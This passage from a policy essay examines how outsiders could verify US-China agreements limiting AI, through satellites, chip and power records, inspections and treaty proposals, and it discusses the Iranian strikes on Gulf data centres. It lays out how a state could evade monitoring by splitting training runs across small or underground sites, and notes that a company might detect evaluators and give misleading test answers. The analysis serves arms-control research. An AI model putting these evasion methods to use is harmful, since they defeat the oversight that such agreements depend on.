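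American developers rent chips as well. OpenAI mainly uses computers belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's share from the company's disclosures of electrical capacity, such as 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024. Without such disclosures, governments would need cloud companies to identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without a rule requiring this.

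The same chip can train a new model or run an old one, and sales records do not show which it is doing. H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of capacity for some uses, because they leave out memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute grew 2.6 times.

Finally, some of the counted chips are not running. Epoch counts chips on delivery, but owners may need months to install them and connect the power. If Nvidia did find Megaspeed's missing chips in warehouses, those chips had not reached China, but they were not training anything.

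## What outside observation could settle between AI rivals

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit their most powerful AI systems. Each can already learn a good deal about the other's largest data centres from satellite images, and something about its chips from sales records. The table shows how much each could learn about AI development more broadly, from the buildings to how people use the finished models.

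| Part of AI development | What outsiders can see | What they can establish | How a government could dispute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings | Construction, size, cooling equipment | Existence, and often function at the largest sites | By calling an AI site an ordinary data centre |
| Power | Substations, turbines, heat, some utility records | Rough capacity | By saying that much of the capacity is spare |
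| Chips | Company accounts, some customs records | A national total, within a wide range | By giving another total that nobody can check |
| Training runs | Almost nothing before an announcement | Very little | By denying that a run took place |
| Model abilities | Tests of released models | The least that a developer can do | By denying that it has anything better |
| Use | Public products, some effects on the world | Little about private use | By giving another cause for the effects |

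Outside observation would help most with an agreement that limited something visible. If two countries agreed to build no more data centres above 100 megawatts, analysts would probably catch a violation during construction. Most sites take 18 to 30 months from plan to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. But the limit would restrain AI less each year, because newer chips do more calculation with the same power. The limit also wouldn't show either government what the other's models could do.

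### Training runs, abilities and use

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves, which takes computers weeks or months. From above, a data centre doing this looks the same as one answering customers' questions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that measurements inside the building, such as its electricity use, might distinguish the two, but they consider these too coarse to check rules on particular kinds of training or use. Outsiders usually learn about a training run when the company releases or describes the model.

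Anyone can test a released model. A high score shows that the company can build a model at least that good, but a low score does not rule out a stronger model that the company has kept to itself. Baker and colleagues also warn that a dishonest company might recognise a tester's questions or internet address and supply misleading answers.

In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Measuring it requires running the model on text it has not seen before and recording the probabilities, so outsiders would depend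 on the company to provide the right model. They could not work out perplexity from the size of a building or the number of chips in it.

Outsiders may notice the effects of a model's use, such as unusual economic, scientific or military progress. They would still have to show that AI was responsible, and by then the harm might already have happened. A company that used a model only for its own AI research might produce no visible effect for a long time.

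### How far chips resemble uranium

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material. The comparison has some merit because large AI projects, like enrichment programmes, need conspicuous buildings, a lot of electricity and equipment from a few suppliers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips.

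AI inspectors would also have tasks similar to those of nuclear inspectors. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework that the IAEA uses to identify four things to check: that a company did the computing it declared, that the declared models follow the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared computing, and that there are no hidden data centres. The last two closely match the IAEA's searches for undeclared production at known sites and for undeclared sites.

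But chips are much harder to recognise than uranium. At Parchin, inspectors found two particles of uranium in a building that Iran had spent years altering. A chip leaves no such trace. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen, but from a distance a hall full of AI chips can still look like a hall of ordinary servers. After a forbidden training run, the operators could also erase the records and leave the chips unchanged.

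Models are even less like uranium, because people can copy them. Inspectors check nuclear material by adding up what comes in, subtracting what goes out and comparing the result with what is there. If a plant should have 100 kilograms of uranium and they find 92, someone has to explain the missing 8. The same method could work for chips, since a chip can be in only one place at a time. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and copying it leaves the original intact, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

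The amount of uranium in a weapon changes little from year to year, but the computation needed to reach a given AI ability keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut it about threefold a year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continued, the electricity needed to train a model of a given ability would fall almost fivefold in one year and more than a hundredfold in three. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling even faster, by about 13-fold a year. That estimate reflects the price of using models rather than training them, so it suggests that a hidden site could soon do much more with a model it already had.

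For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a particular ability forever. They think monitoring should focus on the most advanced systems, which would give governments time to prepare defences before those systems' abilities spread.

### A training run small enough to miss

A large training run can need less power than the sites that analysts find most easily. Consider a run of 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. That is about ten times the figure that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, gave for the most powerful systems of the time. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at most, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need:

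10^26 ÷ (100 × 86,400 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40) ≈ 29,000 chips

The site would need about 40 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. The Federation of American Scientists study focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because they are easier to see. Smaller sites may be in existing buildings or city centres.

A government that wanted to hide the run could make each site smaller still.

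| Change to the plan | Chips per site | Power per site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29,000 H100s | 40 MW |
| Take 300 days | 9,800 H100s | 14 MW |
| Wait a year for algorithms three times as efficient | 9,800 H100s | 14 MW |
| Use the chips projected for Google's fifth Omaha building | 29,000 H100-equivalents | 7 MW |
| Divide the work among 20 sites, with 30% more chips in total | 1,900 H100s | 3 MW |

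An analyst who had a tip about where to look would probably identify a 40-megawatt site by its cooling equipment. But a government could combine several of these changes, and a 3-megawatt site could pass for many other kinds of building.

The leading companies currently have much larger sites. Colossus 2, with an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could do the whole run in under three days. But its visibility is a poor guide to what analysts would see under an agreement. As Scher and Thiergart point out, developers who face no limits will probably train in a few large data centres, while a government breaking an agreement would have a reason to spread its chips out.

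### What the verification proposals expect from satellites

Most researchers who have studied how to verify an AI agreement give satellites a supporting role. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods and sort them by how much cooperation they need. Five of them, including satellite imagery, electricity monitoring and customs data analysis, need none from the suspected country. A government could evade each of these. It could put a data centre underground and release the heat into a large body of water, build it inside a power station to disguise its electricity use, or fill it with old or locally made chips that customs officers would not notice.

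Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. They think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they do not expect it to be the "load-bearing" part of an agreement.

Baker and colleagues are stricter, because they ask whether a method would work against a state determined to defeat it. They list satellite images, other open sources and inspections for undeclared sites among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either too limited or "clearly circumventable". Their main methods are security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They would account for chips rather than electricity because electricity has many other uses. Satellites are already available and need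 nobody's permission, whereas the devices and sensors need access to data centres, and all the main technical methods need further development.

Satellites have a larger role in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The draft also copies the Cold War rules that protected each side's satellites and banned deliberate concealment.

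The table shows how useful Scher and colleagues think three methods would be for finding clusters in another country.

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity monitoring | Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
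| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Little or no use | Very useful |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Little or no use | Little or no use | Very useful |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Little or no use | Little or no use | Somewhat useful |

These ratings are judgements, and the times assume about 2.5 times as much calculation per chip as the earlier example. Even at the slower speed, 1,000 chips could break the ban in a month and 100 chips in about ten months. Satellites would therefore be little help in finding some clusters that could break the treaty's main limit. To find these, Scher and colleagues rely more on sales records and whistleblowers. They would use satellites and electricity data mainly to find the largest clusters and suspicious electricity users. They also suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data centre.

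Under the draft treaty, a government could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. An operator could erase a lot of data in that time, but removing 10,000 chips would be much harder, since they would fill about 1,250 eight-chip servers and officials could search vehicles leaving the site.

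The annual limit on inspections would make satellite images more useful. Suppose a country has 100 suspicious buildings, one of which is a hidden data centre. Twenty random inspections would have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If images and power records ruled out 60 of the buildings, the chance would rise to 50 per cent. But each inspection would need a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The current draft would apparently let either country block an inspection of its own site.

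Wasil and colleagues argue that several imperfect methods can make up for one another's weaknesses. Five independent methods that each had a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site would together have an 83 per cent chance, enough to meet the 63 per cent requirement in the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model. In practice the methods would not be fully independent. Putting a data centre underground, for example, would hide it from ordinary cameras and make it harder for thermal sensors to find. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater would look for the weakest point in the monitoring. If monitors had a 90 per cent chance of catching misuse of a known data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, the cheater would build a hidden one.

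### Hidden and distributed computing

Scher and Thiergart worry most about distributed training, in which several distant sites work on the same model. If monitors watched only data centres with 100,000 H100s, they would miss 20 sites with 5,000 each. A site that size would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. According to a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a government might not need new buildings.

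Splitting the work would make training less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily afford to pay 30 per cent more. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres, but it had fast links between them. A government would have to connect its secret sites without attracting attention.

The people who build a hidden site may reveal it even if satellites miss it. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. The government building it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and an employee could disclose the project. An underground site would need less unusual skills, but it would still cost more and involve more people than an ordinary one. Satellite images might also show the digging, as they did at Pickaxe Mountain, and inspectors could then ask about the site.

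The government would also have to get 100,000 chips to equip 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Complete sales records should show that these chips were missing, but no complete records exist. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken about 663,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, over six times the number the 20 sites would need. For chips made in China, other governments would depend on Chinese records. Tracking is therefore more promising for new chips than for those already sold, and an agreement would have to begin with a difficult search for the old ones.

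Consumer machines could also be a problem. Baker and colleagues accept that if a network of thousands of ordinary devices could train a powerful model, it would defeat methods that focus on AI chips. They think whistleblowers might still reveal the network because so many people would be involved.

### Site maps and the attacks on Gulf data centres

Governments may also scatter or bury data centres to protect them. Early in the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers permanently lost data. The sites were still offline in mid-September, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026), and Amazon gave no date for their recovery (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East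 data centers*).

Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said in July that they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). That claim is less certain than the drone damage because it came from the attackers.

Iran has since threatened to do more. In October its state media warned that another American attack could put data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables at risk (PressTV, *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia*, 2026). In late November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American-linked data centres in the region (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). He said Iran had identified a list of American economic targets (TechSpot, *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*, 2026).

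A public database of AI sites could help an attacker draw up a list of targets. Epoch AI's annotated images mark the power and cooling equipment. Delaying the images would do little to protect buildings that stay in the same place for years. But Iran probably did not need a database to find the Gulf sites, since companies and governments there publicise their largest projects. Taking the databases down would hinder researchers more than it would hinder a determined attacker.

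Rival governments could exchange lists of sites in confidence instead. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar danger. They think deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk for data centres. Deterrence did not stop Iran from attacking the Gulf sites, though Iran was already at war at the time. A confidential list would be harder for third countries to obtain, but the public could not check it.

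The United Arab Emirates' response to Iranian attacks suggests how attacks could make AI development harder to observe. In September, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the country was quietly changing its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI project. According to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), it was replacing a single campus of ten square miles (26 square kilometres) near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran had named the campus as a target. Tom's Hardware reported that the country was also considering underground data centres.

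Splitting the campus would not hide it. If the Emirates divided 5 gigawatts among 20 sites, each would average 250 megawatts, well above the size at which analysts find sites easiest to see. Building underground would hide much more, although the heat would still have to come out somewhere. Burying a data centre could also cause disputes under the draft treaty's ban on deliberate concealment, because a rival could reasonably suspect a government of hiding chips even if the government reasonably said it was protecting the site from missiles.

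### Unequal openness and the risk of a race

China can learn more about American data centres from public records than the United States can about Chinese ones, such as Huawei's Horinger site. China therefore has less to gain from exchanging information, and might want something else in return for opening its sites.

But public records do not cover everything in the United States either, and Chinese officials may worry about secret government computing. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because inspectors would find it much harder to get in. Chinese officials could also dismiss public estimates as partisan, since American researchers produce many of these estimates.

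Better information could also speed up a race. Outsiders can see construction long before the chips arrive, so a government may react to data centres that will open late or never. Baker and colleagues cite a report that technology lobbyists helped turn the US Congress against AI regulation by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Pictures of a huge Chinese building site would strengthen that argument, just as pictures of missile silos helped politicians who wanted new nuclear weapons.

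Accurate figures can also reduce alarm, as Kristensen's did when he showed that China could not have 3,000 warheads. But they may affect the two sides differently. An estimate that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 could convince American officials that they can safely slow down, and Chinese officials that they need to build faster.
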